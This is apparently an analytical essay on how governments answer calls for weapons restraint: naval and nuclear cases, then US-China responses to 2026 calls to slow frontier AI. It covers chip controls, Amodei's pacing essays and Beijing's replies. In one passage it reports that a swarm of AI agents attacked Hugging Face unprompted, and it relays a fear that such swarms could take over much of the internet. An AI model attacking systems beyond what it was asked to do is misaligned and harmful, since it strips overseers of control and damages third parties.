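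The same administration was also pressing West Germany and Brazil to drop part of their nuclear deal, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel that had come from the United States. Japanese officials complained that European countries did not face the same restriction, and the two governments agreed that the Tokai reprocessing plant could run for a limited period. The sharpest objections in 1977 were to these demands on other countries, while governments could ignore what Carter did at home. However, the demands and the domestic halt were part of one policy, and foreign officials had reason to see the halt as preparation for pressure on them.

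President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but Barnwell never opened. Reprocessing was more expensive than buying fresh uranium, so Carter had probably given up less than he and the industry thought.

### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States stop nuclear tests. On 28 July he wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop on 6 August and continue the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States joined it. The United States did not, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. He ended it only after an American test in February 1987. By then the United States had tested more than 20 times since the halt began.

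American officials' stated reasons for refusing had little to do with national honour. They doubted they could verify a halt. They were also partway through building a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

Some officials also thought Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence system. They may have been partly right. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet document, prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, that outlined how limits on testing could constrain American work on space-based weapons.

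The publicity added to American officials' suspicion. The Soviet news agency announced the moratorium the day after Gorbachev's letter, and the officials called it a "grandstand call". After receiving the letter, they had likewise hurried to invite Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, so that the White House could announce the invitation first. The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

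Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium did some good later by reviving interest in limits on testing. Experts from the two countries held six meetings on the subject between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1990 the two governments ratified two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill also cite scholars who credit Gorbachev's persistence with reducing Western distrust. But in 1984 Reagan had proposed that the two countries exchange visits to test sites, so some of the technical work might have happened without the moratorium.

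Another Soviet offer had more effect because part of the American government accepted it. In 1983 Gorbachev's predecessor Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. The Reagan administration tested such a weapon in 1985, and Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Some form of this restriction lasted until 1995, according to Bunn and Holloway. The offer probably helped members of Congress who already opposed the weapons, much as Tirpitz had feared that Churchill's offers would help his own opponents in the Reichstag.

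### Troops in 1988, warheads in 1991

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops in two years, whatever NATO did. The plan included withdrawing 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe, which went further than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. The following May, NATO agreed to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. The two alliances signed a treaty on conventional forces in November 1990. Bunn and Holloway think Gorbachev's initiative had more important long-term results than any other they studied.

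The fastest response came three years later. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range land-based missiles, and remove the shorter-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He planned to do this regardless of the Soviet response, but he listed similar steps he wanted Moscow to take. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with his own list, which went further in some respects. The United States planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others, while Bunn and Holloway put the expected Soviet withdrawals at over 10,000.

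Both governments had their own reasons for these cuts. A coup attempt in August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and he wanted to save money. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser considered one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles during a deepening economic crisis. The Soviet Union had begun withdrawing warheads from its outlying republics before Bush spoke, so it would probably have made some of the withdrawals anyway.

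Many senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. The defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to eliminate the country's nuclear bombers. These objections had more to do with trust and the interests of the armed services than with national honour. Moving quickly also meant that neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals, and no treaty has since limited these shorter-range weapons.

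In his reply, Gorbachev also declared another one-year halt to nuclear tests. The United States responded about a year later, when Congress passed a law restricting tests and Bush signed it in October 1992. The United States has not tested since. Gorbachev had made much the same offer in 1985 without success, which suggests that the state of relations mattered more than the step itself. The Soviet Union had also dissolved by 1992, which removed much of the American reason for testing.

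### Anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from the ground, leaving a large cloud of debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind and called on other countries to make the same promise. More than 30 did. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to make the promise. Russia and China voted against it.

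The two governments argued that the pledge was too narrow, because it would still allow countries to build and use such missiles. They preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space. China also argued that the United States, which had destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, had already finished the testing it needed. Reagan had made a similar objection to the Soviet moratorium.

Who made the proposal may have mattered too. In a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Simon Cleobury writes that no country opposes the pledge in principle but that some do not want to support an American initiative. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to the UNIDIR study, thinks Russia and China now oppose a sensible measure more strongly if the United States proposes it than if a third country does. He suggests that countries in the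 Global South take the lead. If he is right, reactive devaluation can affect responses to unilateral restraint as well as to demands.

We cannot tell from the votes how Russia and China would have reacted to the pledge alone, because they were voting on a request to join it. We can learn little from their later behaviour either. China has acknowledged destroying a satellite only once, in 2007, so a few years without another case would be weak evidence about the pledge's effect.

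### What made a response more likely

Bidgood and Revill compare three of these cases in detail: Nixon's renunciation, Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium and the 1991 withdrawals. They find that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides have finished modernising their weapons, when their leaders already have some trust in each other, and when the rival needs to save money. They also recommend talking privately before announcing anything publicly, and taking steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse.

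They acknowledge that three cases cannot establish a general rule. Nearly all the favourable conditions were present in 1991 and nearly all were absent in 1985, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered. Private notice alone can't explain the difference, because Gorbachev gave Reagan a day's warning in 1985, while Bush's envoy briefed Gorbachev on the morning of the announcement in 1991. But Bush also telephoned Gorbachev to discuss the plan, and the two men had worked together for years.

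Some of this advice is hard to follow. Governments are most willing to give up weapons they no longer need, but giving those up convinces rivals least. A government that hasn't finished modernising could send a stronger signal by holding back, but few leaders would want to make that sacrifice. UNIDIR's advice to talk privately first also conflicts with Osgood's rule that the rival should not be able to predict an initiative before it is announced.

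Bunn and Holloway found that most of the successful Cold War steps were conditional. Private talks preceded all the successful steps taken in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. A condition protects a leader from critics at home, who can be told that the country will resume if its rival does not cooperate. The two major exceptions, in 1988 and 1991, came when tensions had already fallen and going first was less risky. Comparing conditional with unconditional steps therefore also means comparing tense periods with calmer ones.

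Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles is a recent failure. In February 2019, as the United States was leaving the treaty that banned these missiles, Russia said it would not deploy them in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies, which had accused Russia of already breaking the treaty, showed little interest. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst writing in the UNIDIR study, argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat. He also mentions that Russia may have held back because it lacked the industrial capacity to deploy more missiles.

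Other unilateral limits have lasted without producing a treaty. India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises. Rabia Akhtar, another contributor, thinks such steps may do more to make a rival predictable than to bring about negotiations. Cleobury notes that American, British, French and Russian moratoria on making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons have not persuaded China or Pakistan to negotiate a ban.

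### Compared with demands

| Approach | Cases | Nationalist resistance in the target | Restraint gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public demand, little leverage or few concessions | Germany 1907–13, Brazil 1977, India 1996 | Strong | No clear gain |
| Demand backed by leverage or a bargain | Japan 1921–22, South Korea 1975–76, Taiwan 1976–88, India 1995, Iran 2013–15 | Strong in Japan and Iran, mostly private in South Korea and Taiwan | Substantial, but often partial or temporary |
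| First step tied to a matching response | Tests in 1958, 1963 and 1985–87 | Little, but much suspicion of propaganda | A 34-month halt and a treaty, then no match in 1985–87 |
| First step kept whatever the response | Biological weapons 1969, reprocessing 1977, warheads 1991, satellites 2022 | Little in 1969 and 1991, some in 1977, mixed with rivalry in 2022 | Large withdrawals in 1991, a treaty that Moscow secretly broke, and no clear gain in 1977 or 2022 |

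The first steps met less nationalist resistance than the public demands. Officials in the target country usually complained that the sender wanted publicity or had nothing left to test, not that foreigners were dictating to their country. But the targets also differed, since most of the first steps were between the United States and the Soviet Union, which largely treated each other as equals. Japan, South Korea, Brazil and India faced demands to accept tighter limits than other countries, so they had more reason to feel slighted.

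The first steps did not clearly gain more restraint than demands did. The largest response, in 1991, was a set of cuts that suited Soviet officials anyway. None of the seven steps is known to have made a rival give up something it was determined to keep. American and French pressure came closer in South Korea, which cancelled a plutonium plant it had defended for months. But unlike a refused demand, a first step limits one side's weapons even if the rival does nothing.

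These cases cannot test the advice to hold back and ask for nothing, because the sender asked for something each time. Two American policies come closer. In the early years of spaceflight, American officials told Congress and the press that they did not intend to destroy Soviet satellites, without explicitly asking for the same in return. Neither side attacked the other's satellites, and later treaties protected this arrangement. But restraint suited both countries, because each wanted its own satellites to survive.

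Under the other policy, the United States stopped increasing its number of long-range missiles from the late 1960s, while the Soviet Union overtook it and kept building. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass treated this as evidence that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate restraint. Bunn and Holloway exclude the policy from their cases because the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile, so its ability to strike the Soviet Union was not falling.

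Statistical studies that Bunn and Holloway cite suggest that asking a rival to reciprocate helps. GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat, apparently because it combined repeated friendly steps with a request. A single friendly act without a request often failed to overcome inertia in the rival's bureaucracy. An invitation that leaves the rival free to choose its response may get the rival's attention without sounding like an order.

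Holding back first can also provoke nationalist resistance at home. After Gorbachev announced troop cuts in 1988, Soviet commanders complained that NATO had not given enough in return and still refused to discuss cuts to its navies. They thought he had sacrificed Soviet security, and many people who agreed supported the coup against him in August 1991. The loss of Eastern Europe and the approaching break-up of the Soviet Union probably angered them more than the troop cuts did. Still, Gorbachev would have been easier to defend if he had obtained matching cuts from NATO.

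## How China and the United States have answered outside calls to restrain AI

China had been under American chip controls for almost four years when the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. The request therefore came from a country that was already limiting China's means to compete. Two of the companies later said they had slowed some of their own work, so they are partial examples of one side holding back first. Outsiders have made milder requests of the United States, mostly that it accept common rules, and it has refused several of these requests.

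### The chip drive before and after October 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and of the equipment for making them. It has since extended the controls to more chips, tools and design technology. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls' main effect has been to speed up China's effort to make its own chips and equipment.

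The Chinese government began its most ambitious chip programme in 2014 and 2015, years before the US export controls on chips, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. The government wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

The size of China's main national chip fund gives a rough idea of the earlier trend. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, about 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, so perhaps 44 billion of it was extra money that followed the controls. The estimate is loose because it relies on a single earlier interval. The United States had also acted against the Chinese telecommunications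 companies ZTE and Huawei before the second round, so that round may already have been a response to pressure.

Besides money, Chinese firms' preference for foreign chips was an obstacle. For decades they resisted government pressure to buy Chinese chips because foreign ones generally worked better. CSIS argues that the controls changed their minds by adding the risk that they would suddenly lose their foreign supply.

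| Chinese-made share of China's market | Share | Official target |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment, before the controls | 10–15% | |
| Chip-making equipment, 2024 | 25% | |
| Chip-making equipment, 2025 | 35% | 30% |
| All chips, 2025 | about 30% | 70% by end of 2025 |
| AI chips, 2026 (forecast) | 50% | |

The equipment figures are the best evidence that the controls made a difference. Chinese toolmakers had won little of the market by 2021, after seven years of state support, and then at least doubled their share within four years. But they were also improving, and the government was ordering some customers to switch away from foreign suppliers. In 2024, it reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The equipment gains probably came mostly from tools for making older types of chip. CSIS acknowledges that nobody has comprehensive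 data on how fast China is replacing foreign suppliers.

China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the controls applied to less than three months of that year, so the fall is weaker evidence of early damage than it seems.

Firms had a commercial reason to switch, but the government's behaviour is harder to explain on commercial grounds. The Trump administration's approval of sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, did not restore the old trade. Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planned a cap on imports. CSIS quotes the justification that escaping the American "chokehold" matters more in the long run than temporary advances. That could express resentment, but a government that expects another cut-off would want to protect its new chipmakers anyway.

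### More Chinese chips, less computing power

The controls could have enlarged China's chip industry and still slowed its frontier AI, so whether they backfired depends on which of the two is measured. A rising domestic share of computing power is consistent with both effects. If China imported 90 units of AI computing power a year and made 10 before the controls, then imported 40 and made 40 afterwards, the domestic share would have risen from 10% to 50% while the total fell from 100 units to 80.

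| | Imported | Made in China | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |

In this hypothetical case, domestic production quadruples, but AI developers have a fifth less computing power than before. The shortfall would be even larger compared with what they would have had without controls, because demand for AI computing has been growing fast.

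Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still describes China as short of chips in December 2026, and puts its AI six to seven months behind America's. CSIS also says the export controls slowed the deployment of large AI models, at least at first.

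*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%. This small gap does not prove that US chip export controls failed. With unlimited chips, China might have been ahead by now, but it might also have had a weaker chip industry and less reason to make its models efficient.

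Supporters and critics of the controls disagree partly about how long the competition will last. In a paper on what AI competition might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued for tighter limits on Chinese labs' computing power so that democracies could secure a commanding lead by then. CSIS looks further ahead and warns that any advantage may be short-lived, because the controls have helped create the customers that Chinese chipmakers lacked. A temporary chip shortage could greatly benefit the United States if the next two or three years matter most, but those new customers may matter more if the competition lasts for decades.

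The export controls probably made the Chinese chip industry larger than it would otherwise have been, which would mean they backfired if the aim was to prevent a rival industry. They probably also reduced the computing power available for Chinese AI. Both effects came from denying China technology rather than from asking it to slow down.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to control it. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

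His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

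The essay's demand on China was indirect. It asked American companies to slow down and left any request to Beijing to governments. But it also proposed policies against China. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation, and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Qi adds that Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Only days earlier, American agencies had accused Chinese developers of distilling aggressively.

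The offer to China was also limited. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. American companies would then give up time they could spare, and would stop slowing once China threatened to catch up. The chip controls would remain even if China cooperated. In terms of the earlier model, M was small, and the controls were used for denial rather than leverage.

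Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how this might look from Beijing. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, she asked in the KPBS story, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

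### How Beijing and its newspapers replied

On 14 September, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the calls. He replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. According to Qi, he also appealed to all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that Guo did not directly address the proposals to slow down. He criticized how the Americans had raised the subject but made no commitments on China's behalf.

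State newspapers were blunter. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. In the passages that Mint quotes, the editorial did not dismiss the risk of losing control of AI, but argued that excluding China would increase it. According to Forbes BiH, the newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to hold China back and widen the technological gap before negotiating a conditional slowdown.

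The next day, a China Daily editorial called the push "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The editorial described support from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also said that China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and welcomed the two governments' planned AI talks.

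The two editorials objected to who would lead and who would write the rules. The *Spectator* made a similar complaint about Campbell-Bannerman in 1907, saying that Britain was asking other countries to guarantee its naval supremacy. Both objections were partly about status, but they also described the proposed terms fairly.

The experts Qi interviewed were even more suspicious. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications specialist, said that companies call for a slowdown when they find it harder to stay ahead. This resembles reactive devaluation, because he concluded from who was making the proposal that it must serve their interests. He also predicted that none of the companies would really slow down, which later events could test. Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the safety argument gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

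Some American supporters of a slowdown had not endorsed the China policies. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu* notes that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay in general terms without addressing those policies. The editorials gave this distinction little attention.

### The view from a Chinese lab

Some Chinese AI developers were angry too. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI openly and cheaply. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and said this was why he had joined DeepSeek and stayed.

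Hymans argues that outside pressure can make nuclear scientists work harder. If that is true of other experts, this post matters more than another editorial would. Zhang found that comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported Liu, and thinks developers who once felt they had much in common with their American counterparts are starting to see them as hostile.

But Liu also gave a reason for working that had nothing to do with nationality. If he slacked off, he wrote, other companies would develop AI anyway and end his career in the same way. He had chosen DeepSeek before September, so the essay cannot explain why he joined, and the post does not show whether he or his colleagues worked harder afterwards. His complaint was mainly about who would own advanced AI, and Anthropic's support for chip controls had probably already offended him on that question.

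### Why September is a weak test

The September exchange provoked much nationalist resistance, but it does not show what happens when one government asks another to slow its AI. The proposal came from company heads and their own government opposed it, so a Chinese leader who wanted a mutual slowdown had no American government offer to accept. On 14 September Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS.

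The chip restrictions proposed in the essay also make it hard to tell how much of the anger was about the slowdown. At the time, China's Commerce Ministry was rejecting the American agencies' charges about distillation and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly of the AI industry. A better test would be to make the same request to Chinese officials twice, once with the chip restrictions and once without.

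Nobody has shown that the call made China's AI programme larger. DeepSeek had released a new model by 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, but it must have trained the model earlier. Mint expected Chinese developers to continue with their existing approach, which would defy the call. Chinese survey respondents have reacted to reminders of American technology sanctions, but they do not decide how much is spent on AI.

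### Restraint by the companies and a reply from Hong Kong

By the end of November, the companies could point to some restraint of their own. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments; testing and audits; outside evaluators within companies; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and a slower pace for the most advanced models. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, he had in mind a period of 60 to 90 days in which advanced models could not improve their own abilities autonomously. He also said Anthropic had delayed developing its next model by at least six weeks to add security measures.

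On the same day, OpenAI published Altman's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes adjustable limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and safeguards that a developer must demonstrate before passing each threshold. Altman also writes that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both companies therefore claimed to have done what Ma had predicted none of them would do.

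Both OpenAI and Amodei departed from the advice to hold back and ask for nothing. OpenAI asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment, and Amodei still wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, lists three bills that Amodei supported, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He saw them as ways to restrain China while American developers took precautions, so the new restraint was again paired with efforts to deny China technology.

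Senior Chinese researchers replied on 2 December at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". He did not want regulators to curb progress over a single worry. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He apparently still distrusted the companies' motives, even though they claimed to have slowed down.

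Both men also supported some limits. Gao said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's speed limit addresses a similar danger. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that a company might not know in advance when its model would cross a limit.

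They rejected a general slowdown but accepted limits on particular kinds of system, so their disagreement with Amodei was narrower than the headlines suggested. They are advisers and academics, and the government may not share their views. They also spoke only two days after the essays appeared, too soon for Chinese companies to have reciprocated.

An American slowdown might also slow Chinese AI, even without China's consent. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers benefit from following closely behind American labs because they can learn from released models through distillation, copy methods that have been shown to work, and read published research. The article estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, roughly twice the present gap. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer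 to learn from them, so the gap might not change much.

Limits on computing power in the United States would reduce the American lead more, though the country would probably keep some of it, according to the same article. If these estimates are right, the fear that China would carry on at full speed is exaggerated. In that case, a slowdown in China would not by itself be evidence of reciprocity, because Chinese developers might have slowed only because they had lost the models they were following.

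### What China agreed to in the same months

While Chinese newspapers attacked the September essay, other parts of the Chinese state were warning about some of the same dangers. On 14 September, the day of Guo's reply, the national standards administration published an updated AI safety framework, prepared under the guidance of the internet regulator. According to The Straits Times, the framework described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and raised the possibility that the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control.

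The framework can't be a response to an essay that was two days old. Chinese leaders had been making similar statements for months. In June Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control" of technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, and in July Xi Jinping said that people must always control AI, according to TVN24. The American call neither created nor ended this concern. But naming a risk does not limit development, and reports on the framework describe no cap on what Chinese companies may build.

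Chinese officials also say that some of the danger comes from abroad. In an essay on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to quickly find weaknesses in China's critical systems and attack them. TVN24 reports that he gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. A government that believes this has reason to want safeguards on American AI, but also to build equally capable systems for its own defence.

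The two governments did make some progress together. After Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence") and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November. The announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

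On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so the public has only his account. The agreement would extend Xi's November 2024 understanding with Joe Biden that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The terms are the same for both countries and neither has to give up a model or a chip, so the agreement is easy to accept but a poor guide to whether either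 would accept a limit on its frontier AI.

As of early December, there was no public sign that the dialogue had met by its November deadline. The Free Press Journal describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear, and says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke suggested that the two sides start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

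The delay is weak evidence of a backlash against the American calls. Both governments agreed to the dialogue after the September essay and the angry editorials, and the speakers in Hong Kong still saw room for cooperation. The two countries' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 also produced no limits on development, at a time when nobody was pressing either government for a slowdown as publicly as the American executives did in 2026.

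### The United States as a target

American officials have also refused outside rules for AI, although the most direct calls for the United States to slow down have come from some of its own company heads. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries signed, including China.

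Britain also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of nationalist resistance on its own. Vance's explanation is better evidence, because he appealed to America's leadership in the technology and its right to decide how to regulate its own companies.

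In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN had just set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. Neither could order a country to stop training a model. Kratsios was rejecting an authority the UN had not claimed, perhaps because he feared these bodies would lead to stronger ones. Targets of other demands have also worried that one concession would bring another.

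European rules apply more pressure, because American companies must follow them to sell in Europe. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on exports of American technology and chips against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. He complained that such rules spared China's largest technology companies. Most of these rules concern online markets, content and taxes, so his reaction is weak evidence of how he would respond to limits on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable models, but it requires companies to assess and reduce the risks from these models and does not cap what the models can do.

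Not all American AI companies joined the White House in resisting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies with European customers have a commercial reason to cooperate that the White House does not share. Signing also gave companies a simpler way to show that they were following EU law.

Trump repeated the refusal in November 2026 at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements required careful watching. At the same summit, on Bessent's account, he agreed with Xi that humans must stay involved in military decisions. Like the Chinese government, he could reject outside control in public and still accept a mutual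 commitment that required little of his own country.

None of these outside requests clearly made American policy more permissive. Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. His administration was already committed to lighter regulation when it made the refusals that look like defiance, and in some cases no one had demanded restraint.

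American opinion is not united behind Trump either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders support AI legislation. VOA quotes one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Because these demands are domestic, Trump cannot dismiss them as interference by foreign governments, and he has instead suggested that they help China.

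### Where the two countries' arguments agree

Mint saw similarities between the Chinese and American replies in September. The two governments do share some arguments, but they disagree about international rules.

| Question | Chinese officials, advisers and state media | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Whom would a slowdown help? | American companies that want to stay ahead | China, which could overtake the United States |
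| What should come first? | Development, with limits on particular dangerous systems | Development, with as few new rules as possible |
| Could people lose control of AI? | Yes, according to the premier and the 2026 framework | A "hoax" in September, something "to watch" in November |
| Who should set international rules? | A global body that includes China, with a leading role for the UN | National governments, with no global regulator |

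Both sides argue that those who call for restraint want an advantage. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that critics of AI were helping people who did not want it to succeed, a group that "could also be China". Chinese commentators said almost the same about the United States. This suspicion can arise without wounded national pride, since a slowdown by one country could help the other. It becomes nationalist resistance when opponents of restraint also say that foreigners have no right to ask for it, as Vance did, or object to the rank that the proposal would give their country, as the China Daily did.

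Their disagreement about the UN fits their positions in AI. China has fewer advanced chips and faces American export controls, so it gains from a forum where it has an equal voice and many friendly governments. The United States leads in frontier AI and would have more to lose from rules that other countries helped to write. Beijing mostly objects to rules made without it, so a proposal that gave China an equal part in setting limits would answer the China Daily's main complaint. The same proposal would strengthen Trump's complaint, because Washington objects to being bound at all.

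Each country also cites the other's behaviour to explain why it will not slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. The experts in Qi's article took such statements as proof that talk of slowing down was insincere. They had some reason to, since the people proposing a slowdown did not control American policy, which was set by people promising to go faster.

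## How far the historical cases carry over to AI

Chinese newspapers complained about American AI proposals in 2026 much as German politicians had complained about British naval proposals in 1907, but the outcome may be different. The outcomes of the naval and nuclear cases depended partly on who was ahead, who relied on whom for supplies, and whether inspectors could count the weapons. AI differs from battleships and bombs in several of these respects.

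Many researchers have still drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, consists largely of software, comes mainly from private companies and changes quickly. Governments also agree less about the dangers of AI than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

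Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what fails, and examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good argument for using history as a source of ideas and warnings, but past cases can be used to predict how a government will answer a demand only if the conditions that shaped the earlier answers are present again.

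| Condition | Where it mattered | Does AI match? |
|---|---|---|
| The sender leads and would keep its lead | Britain and Germany | Yes, but the lead is short and insecure |
| Unequal terms | Washington treaty, NPT | Yes for chip controls, less for a shared limit on training |
| The target depends on the sender | South Korea, Taiwan | Yes for American allies, only partly for China |
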